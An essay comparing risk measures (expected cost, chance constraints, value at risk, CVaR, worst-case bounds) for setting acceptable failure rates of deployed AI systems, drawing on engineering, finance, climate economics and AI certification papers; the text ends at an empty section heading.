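# Which risk measure should define an acceptable failure rate for deployed AI

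## What are a failure rate and a risk measure?

An AI system that answers questions, writes code or acts on a user's behalf will sometimes get things wrong, and whoever deploys it has to decide how often it may fail. Engineers, insurers and regulators have long faced the same question about bridges, aircraft and power stations. They usually estimate how likely losses of each size are, reduce that estimate to one number, and compare the number with a limit. A risk measure is the rule for reducing the estimate to one number. Several risk measures are in common use, and two people with identical data about a system can disagree about whether it is safe enough because they use different ones.

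The word "risk" has different meanings in different fields. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that economists sometimes use it to mean variability and investors use it to mean uncertainty about returns. Safety engineers mean the probability of an event together with its consequences. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, follows the engineers and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The EU AI Act (2024) uses nearly the same wording. Neither text specifies how to combine the two, whereas a risk measure gives a definite rule for doing so. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "combination" could mean multiplying probability by severity, or considering severity first and probability only afterwards,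 and that different systems count as high-risk depending on the reading.

### Failures and harms

A failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not harm follows. The failure rate is the probability of failure per unit of use, written p when the unit is one query.

A model's failure rate depends heavily on the requirement its responses must meet. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave two language models 90 prompts on safety and security topics, 100 times each, and had another model label every response. If only harmful responses count as failures, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B failed 1.3% of the time. The rate rises to 1.7% if responses that should have been refusals also count, and to 7.8% if gibberish counts too. Google's Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time on the narrowest definition and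 19.5% on the other two, because it produced no gibberish. On the same 18,000 responses, Gemma's failure rate is therefore about four times GPT-OSS's on the narrowest definition, eleven times on the middle one and two and a half times on the broadest.

A failure is also not yet a harm. Suppose a customer-service agent tries to pay a refund above its permitted limit. That is a failure, but if a check on the company's server blocks the payment, nobody loses anything. Harm can also arise with no failure at all, when someone misuses a system that works as designed or when the design itself is harmful. For the harms that do start with a failure, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, splits the average loss per request into three factors:

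average loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

If the agent attempts an excessive refund once in 1,000 requests, the check misses one in 50 of those attempts, and the average overpayment is $200, the average loss is 0.001 × 0.02 × $200, or 0.4 cents per request. Each factor needs its own evidence. The attempt rate comes from testing the model, the miss rate from testing the check against deliberate failures, and the average overpayment from the accounts. A model's benchmark score can help estimate only the attempt rate.

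### Choosing the event and the unit

Exposure is the amount of use over which we count failures. It can be a number of queries, users, hours or years, and a failure rate is meaningless unless the exposure is specified.

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difficulty. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days. It might also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case anyone who stays out until evening is almost certain to get wet. Similarly, the probability that a particular interaction with an AI system causes harm differs from the probability that some interaction causes harm this year. If a system does harm once in a million interactions, a user starting a conversation has little to worry about, but a service that handles a billion interactions a year should expect about a thousand harmful ones. Both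 descriptions are accurate, and a provider free to choose will be tempted to report the one that sounds smaller. Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of choice "risk hacking" and recommend that regulators ask for estimates under more than one interpretation.

The choice of unit can change a reported rate considerably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week, but in 0.01% of messages. These rates measure distress among users, not bad answers by the model, but the arithmetic is the same for failures. Both percentages look small, but with the traffic reported in UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which includes more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, they come to roughly half a million people a week and about 250,000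 messages a day. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can shift the estimates considerably, since even a very accurate detector will produce many false alarms when the signs are this rare.

A deployed model also often receives orders of magnitude more queries than it did in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). A failure that never appeared in testing can therefore appear after release, even when the test queries perfectly resemble the real ones.

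### From a spread of losses to one number

The loss, L, is the harm done over a stated exposure, for example dollars lost in a year. Nobody knows next year's loss, but an analyst can try to estimate how probable each possible loss is. These probabilities make up the probability distribution of L, and every risk measure is calculated from it.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which grew out of work on nuclear power, sets out a standard way to build a risk curve. The analyst lists what could go wrong, how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst downwards gives a curve showing the probability of suffering at least any given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it gives a rare disaster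 and a frequent nuisance the same risk whenever the products match. For them the whole curve was the risk, and a single number was "not a big enough concept". They accepted that a curve can be reduced to a number to compare designs, but said that this loses a great deal of information. Reducing it to a yes-or-no decision about deployment also loses information.

In a simple example, two AI systems, A and B, each answer 1 billion queries a year. (ChatGPT handled that many messages in under ten hours in mid-2025, at the rate UNU reports.) We assume for now that the failure rates are known exactly and that every error costs its full amount.

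| System | Loss per error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | once in 1,000 queries |
| B | $10 | once in 10,000 queries |
| B | $10 million | once in 10 billion queries |

System A's errors never cost more than $10. System B fails about a tenth as often, but one of its large errors does as much damage as a million of its small ones. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which system is more acceptable. Someone who counts failures will choose B, and someone who looks at how bad a failure can be will choose A.

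There are four main candidates for the rule that should decide:

- The expected cost is the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability.
- A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of a loss above a stated size be at most some small number, δ.
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, for example the worst 5% of years.
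- A worst-case bound is a limit that must hold for every input or scenario in a stated set, however improbable.

Strictly, a chance constraint already contains its limit, but it can be restated as a limit on a single number, the value at risk (VaR). The VaR is the smallest loss that is exceeded with probability at most α, a stated tail fraction. Requiring that losses above $1 million have a probability of at most 5% is the same as requiring that the VaR at 5% be no more than $1 million.

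Risk measures can disagree even about ordinary distributions. Jakeman, Kouri and Huerta's *Surrogate Modeling for Efficiently, Accurately and Conservatively Estimating Measures of Risk*, an engineering paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compares two smooth loss curves, one with a lower average and a longer tail. The long-tailed curve is better by expected loss, with an average of 1.13 against 1.30. The two curves have the same VaR at 25%, the loss that each exceeds a quarter of the time. The long-tailed curve is worse by CVaR, because its average loss over the worst quarter of outcomes is 1.95 against 1.52. Neither curve has an upper limit on the loss, so a worst-case bound over all possible outcomes would reject both.

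The measures also require different information about losses. Expected cost and CVaR are averages, so they need severity on a numerical scale, such as dollars, deaths or hours of outage. A chance constraint or a worst-case bound needs only an agreed order from less bad to worse. This matters for harms with no obvious price. Courts sometimes put a figure on a breach of rights, and Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's court awarded a person €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his data abroad. But they regard money as the wrong kind of measure for free expression or democracy, and suggest ranking such harms instead. Numbering the ranks from one to five and averaging them would impose a numerical scale that the ranking doesn't provide. Srivastava rules this out and would report the probability that harm reaches a given level, which is the quantity a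 chance constraint limits.

### Randomness and ignorance

The example of A and B assumed known failure rates. In practice, evaluators face two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in what the system does. Even if the failure rate p is exactly one in 1,000, nobody can say which query will go wrong. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of p itself.

Kaplan and Garrick use a coin to distinguish probability from frequency. A person can say how likely heads is on the next toss with one number. If asked what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the same person should give a spread of possible shares, because the coin might be biased. Kaplan and Garrick wanted risk analysts to treat accident rates the same way, with an analyst saying, for example, that they were 90% confident that the true rate was no higher than some figure.

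Averaging over the possible failure rates is enough for a single query, but uncertainty about the rate matters over many queries. Suppose an evaluator of system B thinks it equally likely that the $10 million error cannot happen at all and that it happens once in 5 billion queries. The chance that the next query causes the error is then one in 10 billion, exactly as in the table. If the rate were known to be one in 10 billion, B would make about ten large errors over 100 billion queries. The uncertain evaluator should instead expect either none or about twenty. More use evens out the randomness but does not reduce the uncertainty about the rate, so a risk measure based on bad outcomes will give a worse number for the uncertain case even though the average is the same.

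When tests find no failures, an analyst still has to choose what failure rate to report. Gasiola and colleagues describe three options. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies may put the probability at zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and updates it, will put it above zero, and a cautious regulator may use the upper end of a confidence interval. Gasiola and colleagues add that an estimate of zero rewards providers for collecting less data, since they will then observe fewer harms. This seems a strong reason not to accept "no failures seen" as a failure rate, whichever risk measure is used.

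### The form of the measure and the level of the limit

To call a failure rate acceptable takes two decisions: which risk measure to use, and where to set the limit. British nuclear regulation shows that they are separate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" there, and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The form is the same in both cases, a probability per plant-year, and the levels are a hundredfold apart. A regulator could move either number without changing what anyone measures. To limit the average number of deaths instead would change the form. (Developers of the most advanced AI mostly set their limits in another way, by what a model is able to do.)

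Argument can partly settle which form of risk measure to use. One can prove that a given measure does not depend on how large the losses beyond a cut-off are, or calculate how much data is needed to estimate the measure. The choice also depends on values, because it reflects how much more someone minds one large loss than many small ones. Jakeman and colleagues describe a risk measure as combining objective evidence with the decision maker's subjective values.

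No calculation of this kind can determine the acceptable level of risk. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and advise reviewing it when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation. People take risks to gain benefits, and a risk they would otherwise accept becomes unacceptable once they can get the same benefit more safely or reduce the risk at small expense. Testing can establish that system A makes a $10 error once in 1,000 queries. Whether its customers should accept that error rate depends on what the other 999 answers are worth to them, what a more careful system would cost, and whether the people who lose the $10 are the same people who benefit from the answers.

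## Is it enough to keep the expected cost low?

The expected cost is a sum over everything that could go wrong:

expected cost = (probability₁ × loss₁) + (probability₂ × loss₂) + …

For systems A and B, at 1 billion queries a year, this gives:

| System | $10 errors, per query | $10 million errors, per query | Total per query | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.01 | none | $0.01 | $10 million |
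| B | $0.001 | $0.001 | $0.002 | $2 million |

By this measure B is five times better than A. Half of B's expected cost comes from its rare large errors and half from its small ones, and the total is a fifth of the expected cost of A's small errors.

Many specialists use the word "risk" to mean expected cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to an influential reactor safety study of 1975 and notes that some risk analysts accept no other meaning. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose *CENTRY*, a system for monitoring and adjusting an AI system while it runs. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, set a budget for it, and divide the budget among the AI system's data, hardware and models. Their definition assumes that the average is finite and that somebody has already decided how to measure harm, neither of which is guaranteed.

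### What an average is good for

A company can calculate its total expected cost by multiplying the expected cost of one query by the number of queries. Srivastava points out that this works even when a single defect causes many failures at once. Correlated failures make the total cost vary more from year to year, but they don't change its average.

An average in dollars can also be compared directly with a benefit in dollars. B loses its advantage in expected cost if it costs over 0.8 cents more per query to run than A. American regulators have long reasoned this way, and AI developers' safety frameworks sometimes weigh risks against benefits too, though usually without the arithmetic. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, quote the agency's estimate that a stricter limit on fine particles, adopted in 2024, could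 yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Under Circular A-4, the federal guidance on such analyses, agencies should report the full probability distribution of benefits and costs as well as their expected values.

Another argument for relying on expected cost is that, over many independent events, the average cost per event will end up close to it (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015, *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*). This is a good argument for A, which makes a million errors a year, but a weaker one for B, which makes a large error about once in ten years. A century of use would bring only about ten of these large errors, give or take three, and no AI system will stay in service that long.

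The most fundamental justification for minimizing expected cost comes from expected-utility theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. If a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they should choose the option with the highest average utility. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, takes this as the definition of a rational decision about risk. But the theory supports averaging utilities, which Rockafellar and Royset note is equivalent to averaging dollars only when utility changes in proportion to money. That is roughly true for a $10 error but unlikely to be true for an error that costs a small firm $10 million.

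### From failures to losses

Srivastava's three factors (the probability of failure, the probability of harm given failure, and average severity) come from an earlier paper, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). The paper assumes that harm never occurs without a failure and that the failure rate doesn't depend on how much of the work the company has automated. It then shows that if every bad output that takes effect does harm, the probability of harm given failure is the probability that a bad output takes effect before anyone stops it. Engineers can measure this probability, which depends on how fast they detect a fault, how quickly a kill switch works, and whether a human can override the system.

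Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm, and infer that the update had a 98% chance of failing. The inference doesn't work because the formula gives the average loss over all updates, including those that went well, and $440 million is the loss from a single failure. The firm could have lost the same amount that day even if only one update in a thousand failed.

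The example is more useful for comparing remedies. Srivastava and Sah suppose that better oversight would have reduced the chance of harm after a failure from 90% to 15%. Because the factors multiply, this would cut the expected loss by five-sixths at any failure rate. A company that doesn't know how often its model fails can still work out what share of the expected loss a safeguard would remove.

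*R-BED* drops both of the original assumptions. Srivastava estimates every factor for the particular system, with its tools and permissions, and averages severity only over the failures that got past the safeguards. If a refund agent's attempted overpayments average $200, but the ones that get past the server's check average $2,000, using the $200 average would understate the expected loss tenfold.

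Srivastava also wants the middle factor tested by forcing failures with the safeguard on and off. In an invented example, 12 of 40 forced failures cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates differ by a factor of 24, but Srivastava takes the cautious end of each confidence interval and credits the safeguard with reducing harm by a factor of about 2.4.

Harm that occurs without a system failure has to be calculated separately, because there is no failure rate to multiply by. For misuse, Srivastava multiplies the probability of an attempt by its chance of success and the severity of the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar product and subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI. The number of attempts is hard to estimate because attackers respond to the system and its safeguards, so last year's count may be a poor guide to next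 year's.

### Rare disasters

The most familiar objection, raised by Kaplan and Garrick, is that an average can make a rare disaster look no worse than a frequent nuisance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a one in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who considers expected deaths alone must prefer the second. Many people wouldn't prefer it, and their caution doesn't seem unreasonable.

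Defenders of expected utility can reply that the problem is the scale used to measure losses, not the averaging. A utility function can give large losses more weight than their dollar cost alone would. Suppose the badness of an error is the square of its cost. The average badness per query is then 0.1 for A and about 10,000 for B, so B goes from five times better than A to 100,000 times worse. A much smaller adjustment, raising each loss to the power of 1.2, is enough to put A ahead.

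The result depends heavily on what we square, though. Suppose the operator compensates everyone and cares only about its total bill for the year. A's bill is close to $10 million every year. B's is about $1 million in nine years out of ten, and $11 million or more in the remaining one. If we square the annual bill in millions of dollars and take the average, A scores 100 and B scores 14, so B is better again, by a factor of seven. Squaring the annual bill makes sense for an operator or insurer that pays for all the losses, while squaring the loss from each error makes sense if every victim has to absorb it alone.

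So the reply succeeds, but costs no longer add up from query to query, and somebody must decide whose aversion to loss counts. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to estimate the risk without regard to anyone's preferences, and then to bring in the decision maker's attitude to risk. With a public AI service, the decision maker is usually the company, whose attitude to a $10 million loss may be quite unlike that of the customer who suffers it.

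For some quantities, an average is the wrong thing to limit. Rockafellar and Royset give the example of stress in a structure. A beam can break even if its average stress is well below its strength, and low stress on other days doesn't make up for the break. An engineer can still use expected cost, but only by estimating what the collapse would cost instead of averaging the stress.

### Harms without an agreed price

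People disagree about how much money a life or a loss of privacy is worth. Regulators often use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency explained that its earlier figures had often given the public "false precision and confidence".

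Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that the costs to industry are uncertain too. The agency's analysis still gives those costs in dollars, with six lines on how uncertain they are. Hubbell and Krupnick expect the change to favour weaker rules. This seems right, since a benefit with no figure is easy to treat as zero when the costs have one.

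Anyone who refuses to assign a cost to a harm therefore needs another way to limit it. Srivastava proposes recording such harms separately, each with its own tolerance, and never trading an outright prohibition for a business benefit. This limits those harms, but it leaves no overall expected cost by which to rank, for example, a medical chatbot that leaks more patient records against one that gives worse advice.

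### When the average rests on losses nobody has seen

Half of B's expected cost comes from a large error that occurs about once in ten years. Its operator has roughly a 90% chance of getting through the first year without one, and the accounts will then show half the true expected cost. If the large error were ten times as likely as the table assumes, B's expected cost would be $0.011 per query and A would be the better system. A first year without the error would not rule out this higher rate, because there would still be a 37% chance of such a year.

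The problem is worse if losses have no upper limit. Suppose that losses ten times as large are always one-tenth as likely. Losses between $1 million and $10 million then add as much to the average as losses between $10 million and $100 million, and so on without end, so the average is infinite. A distribution has a heavy, or fat, tail when the probability of extreme losses falls off slowly. Some heavy-tailed distributions have a finite average, but a few extreme events can account for most of it.

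*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses per incident are growing. If developers do little to limit extreme losses, rare, severe incidents could make up most of the expected loss. Insurers would then need far more capital for the same expected loss.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance alone can fatten the tail of a probability distribution. In his basic example, future changes in consumption follow a bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are extremely unlikely, but we have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. Averaging over all the widths consistent with the data gives a curve that looks nearly the same in the middle but has much fatter tails. As a disaster gets bigger,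 its probability then shrinks fairly slowly, while the value of a little extra consumption to people who have lost almost everything grows much faster. The average value of that extra consumption, taken over all possible outcomes, is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The infinity in Weitzman's model comes from its utility function, which gives extra weight to large losses. That extra weight was supposed to answer the objection about rare disasters. The average loss in dollars is finite, because people cannot lose more than everything they consume.

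Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor, but the answer then depends on where the floor is. In his illustration, the floor could be 1% or 0.1% of present consumption, depending on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction, which we have no good way to measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. The tails must be very fat, or people must be very averse to risk. The utility function must also treat zero consumption as infinitely bad, which has absurd results. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, society would have to pay however tiny the chance of a collision. The theorem also leaves out policies, and the very worst outcomes give us no reason to prefer one policy to another if nothing we can do would prevent them. Nordhaus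 found no convincing case in which the theorem applied, but he agreed that extreme events sometimes matter enormously. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

Nordhaus seems to be right about the infinity, and Weitzman about the practical problem that an estimate can depend mostly on assumptions about events no one has experienced. For earthquake planning, Nordhaus suggests finding the best policy while considering only fairly common earthquakes, then including rarer and rarer ones to see whether the best policy stops changing. An AI developer could similarly keep raising the largest loss it includes in its estimate. If the expected cost keeps rising too, it is not a sound basis for approving the system.

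Weitzman allowed one legitimate way to avoid this problem, which is to know in advance that the total damage is limited. Engineers can set such a limit for some AI systems. If a company's server blocks any refund above $200 and any total above $50,000 a day, the refund agent's overpayments can't exceed $50,000 a day, and their average is fairly easy to estimate. The damage from a general-purpose model has no obvious limit, because strangers can use it in ways its developer never imagined. Srivastava asks operators of systems that can do severe harm or act at scale for at least one stress scenario, even if the expected loss is low. A stress scenario estimates the loss in a severe but plausible case, with no probability attached.

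### Who bears the loss

Expected cost also doesn't depend on who bears the losses. A's errors cost $10 million a year whether a million customers lose $10 each or 10,000 customers lose $1,000 each because the system keeps misunderstanding their dialect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the rule favors exposing the one person.

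A utility function can account for part of this, since one person losing $1,000 is usually worse than a hundred people losing $10 each. It accounts less well for consent and for who benefits. The encyclopedia suggests that imposing a risk on someone can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A total across everyone can't show whether a system meets that condition, so an operator would have to work out the expected cost and benefit separately for each group the system affects, including people who never chose to use it.

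## What does a limit on the probability of failure guarantee?

An operator who doesn't trust the average can use a chance constraint instead. In symbols, for a loss L, a stated size c and a small probability δ, it requires that

P(L > c) ≤ δ

To limit failures whatever they cost, we replace "L > c" with "the system fails".

Chance-constrained programming began with a study of how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*). Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the planners first treated the problem as a game against nature, but gave this up because planning for the worst case meant assuming the weather had "clairvoyant malevolence". The oil company wanted to meet all demand, but it had already run short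 several times, so the planners looked for a policy that would meet demand "almost all, but not all, the time". Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In a typical version, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the probability of failure within the limit.

The constraint was tolerable partly because, when the company did run short, emergency measures outside its control relieved the crisis. An AI operator who adopts such a constraint also needs a plan for the failures that δ allows.

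A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR, as Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain. If P(L > c) ≤ δ, then c is one of the amounts that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ. The VaR at tail fraction δ is the smallest such amount, so it can't be higher than c. Conversely, if the VaR is no higher than c, any loss above c is also above the VaR, so its probability is at most δ. (Writers on finance usually quote the confidence level instead, so their "95% VaR" is the VaR at a 5% tail fraction.)

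### One query or all of them

An individual limit applies to each query separately, while a joint limit requires that the probability of at least one failure across all n queries be at most δ.

To keep the probability of any failure across n queries to at most δ, it is enough to limit each query's failure probability to δ/n. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any outcome with two or more of the events more than once. The probability of any failure is therefore at most n × δ/n = δ, whether or not the failures are independent.

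Suppose a service that answers 1 billion queries a year is allowed at most a 5% chance of a large error per year. Dividing 5% by 1 billion gives a per-query limit of one in 20 billion. System B makes its $10 million error once in 10 billion queries, which is twice that rate. If its errors are independent, it has a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a year, so it also breaks the yearly limit. If failures tend to occur together, the per-query limit can be far too strict. In the extreme case where either every query fails or none does, a 5% failure rate per query would satisfy the yearly limit.

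The same arithmetic applies to a system with several requirements. If a medical chatbot may leak patient data in at most 1% of conversations and give a wrong dose in at most 5%, up to 6% of conversations could contain at least one of these failures. Sarykalin and colleagues note that little guidance exists on what limits to set, or on whether to set one for each requirement or a single limit for all of them jointly.

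### Losses beyond the line

Consider a limit of at most one loss above $1 million per billion queries. If we read this as a limit on each query, it requires that P(L > $1 million) be at most one in a billion. System A never loses more than $10 on a query, so it passes. System B loses more than $1 million once per 10 billion queries, which is a tenth of the allowed rate, so it also passes. Each of these losses is $10 million, but B would still pass if each were $10 billion.

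The limit guarantees less than its wording suggests. If a system is exactly at the limit and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of two or more such losses in any given billion queries. An operator who wants to promise no more than one needs a joint limit, which applies to all the queries together.

Whether a system passes doesn't depend on how far a loss exceeds the line, so the limit can also rule out a system with a lower expected cost than one it allows. For example, a system that loses $2 million twice per billion queries fails, while one that loses $10 billion once every 2 billion queries passes, although the first has an expected cost of 0.4 cents per query and the second $5.

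Sarykalin and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance. A trader can sell options that pay out only if the market moves sharply. The trader usually keeps the fee and loses nothing, and VaR doesn't reflect the small chance of an enormous loss. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest that traders may prefer VaR for this reason, because a trader who loses the firm's money can find another job, while the firm's owner has to cover the loss. The problem gets worse when people choose investments to minimize VaR. In one of their case studies, the investments with the lowest VaR had a maximum loss about 20% larger than that of the investments with the lowest CVaR.

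### Verdicts that jump or don't add up

A small change in δ can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a regulator allows an operator's total bill for the year to exceed $10.5 million with probability at most δ. A passes at any reasonable δ, since its bill stays close to $10 million. B's bill is usually about $1 million, but it rises to about $11 million or more in the 9.5% of years with at least one large error. B therefore passes if δ is 10%, with a VaR of about $1 million, but fails if δ is 9%, with a VaR of about $11 million. Its VaR is about a tenth of A's at the first level and slightly higher than A's at the second. A small mistake in estimating how often B makes large errors would have the same effect, and nobody is likely to know that frequency to within half a percentage point. Sarykalin and colleagues advise calculating the VaR at several levels.

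Pooling risks can also increase total VaR. Suppose two independent services each have a 4% chance per year of losing $10 million and otherwise lose nothing. At a 5% tail fraction, each has a VaR of zero because the chance of any loss is below 5%. If one company runs both, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and the chance of two is 0.16%. The combined VaR is therefore $10 million, although the separate VaRs add up to zero.

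Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, call this a failure of subadditivity, the property that the combined risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks. VaR doesn't always penalize pooling, though. At a 3% tail fraction, each service has a VaR of $10 million and the pair also has a VaR of $10 million, so pooling appears to halve the total risk.

A company whose two services together exceed a 5% limit could pass by moving one into a subsidiary, without making anybody safer. If a regulator approved 25 such services one at a time, each would meet the limit, but each year there would be a 64% chance of at least one $10 million loss. One remedy, based on the union bound, is to divide the 5% among the services. With two services, each would get 2.5%, and both would fail. But the limit for each service would then depend on how many others there are, so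 somebody would have to keep count of them.

### A limit that a regulator could test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators use a chance constraint to certify AI systems before release. They object that the EU AI Act and similar rules require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their scheme, a regulator first sets the maximum failure rate δ and the operating domain, which is the range of input variations over which the limit must hold. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility.

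*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) introduces a test for models that sort inputs into categories. The test starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph, and makes many copies with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence score the model gives any wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability that a wrong label will score above a chosen threshold. In one example with 10,000 altered copies, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of altered copies should exceed it. A companion method in *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) combines the results for many inputs into one estimate for a whole category, with a margin for sampling error.

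A bell curve lets the tester estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate is only as accurate as the curve. Levy and Katz found that the scores followed a bell curve for fewer than 13% of their test images. For the rest, RoMA applies a transformation that stretches or compresses the scores, then checks again. If the scores still don't fit, it gives no result. A good fit in the middle of the curve is also weak evidence of a good fit in the far tail. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain no scores that far out.

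Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact calculation on six small artificial networks. The two agreed to within one percentage point. For one network, RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.6% when the exact rate was 10.6%, which made the network look safer than it was. These networks failed on between about 10% and 95% of altered inputs, so the comparison shows little about rare failures. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. Levy and colleagues also tested networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, but the exact calculation didn't finish within 24 hours, so RoMA's estimates could not be checked against it.

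Levy and Perl nevertheless take this agreement as confirmation that the method is accurate enough for safety-critical uses, which seems premature. They illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system, borrowing aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours and dividing it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. But RoMA gives a probability per image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If any misread image counts as a failure, meeting the target by the union bound would require a rate of about one in 100 trillion per image. Their procedure also samples only images that the model already classifies correctly, so a full failure rate would have to include the model's ordinary mistakes as well.

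Text causes further difficulties. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When they swapped words for similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores didn't follow a bell curve even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. For the better version, the estimated share of altered sentences classified correctly was 94.4%, and the true share was 94.6%. A chatbot writes free text instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so a tester would first have to sort its answers into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless".

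RoMA also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because it treats changes to the input as random, like those caused by scratches on a lens. An attacker who finds the one change in a billion that fools the model can use it every time, and the certified failure rate then no longer predicts how often the model fails. Levy and Perl accept this restriction and say that the certificate measures ordinary reliability. They also acknowledge that random sampling could miss a small region of inputs where the model fails badly, so RoMA could certify an unsafe system.

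### Building the limit into the system

Developers can also apply a chance constraint while the system is running. *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which an AI model suggests several possible actions or answers and a second model classifies each as safe or unsafe. The system combines these classifications with the second model's error rate on labelled test examples to calculate a cautious estimate of the probability that each suggestion is unsafe. It rejects any suggestion whose estimate is above δ and chooses the best of the rest. If none is left, it takes a default action, such as stopping or declining to answer.

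In a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the method led to 3 collisions in 10 million actions. A standard technique for safe training led to 1,000 to 3,000 at the same level of performance. The researchers had 10 million labelled examples from the simulator. However, the limit applies to each action, and even the strictest one they tried, one in 100,000, would allow about 100 unsafe actions in 10 million, so the result was much better than the limit required.

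Kim and colleagues also tested a small language model that generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt. The rate of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limits. Another AI model labeled the answers for harm, so any harm it missed would not have counted.

The calculation also needs an assumption about how common harmful answers are. Suppose the second model wrongly approves 1% of harmful answers and correctly approves 90% of harmless ones. If 1% of candidate answers are harmful, about one approved answer in 9,000 will be harmful, which satisfies a limit of one in 1,000. If 20% are harmful, perhaps because users are trying to provoke the model, the figure rises to about one in 360 and the system breaks the limit, although neither model has changed. Kim and colleagues suggest continually updating the test data and the assumption, and acknowledge that unfamiliar attacks could undermine the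 guarantee.

### The case for a simple limit

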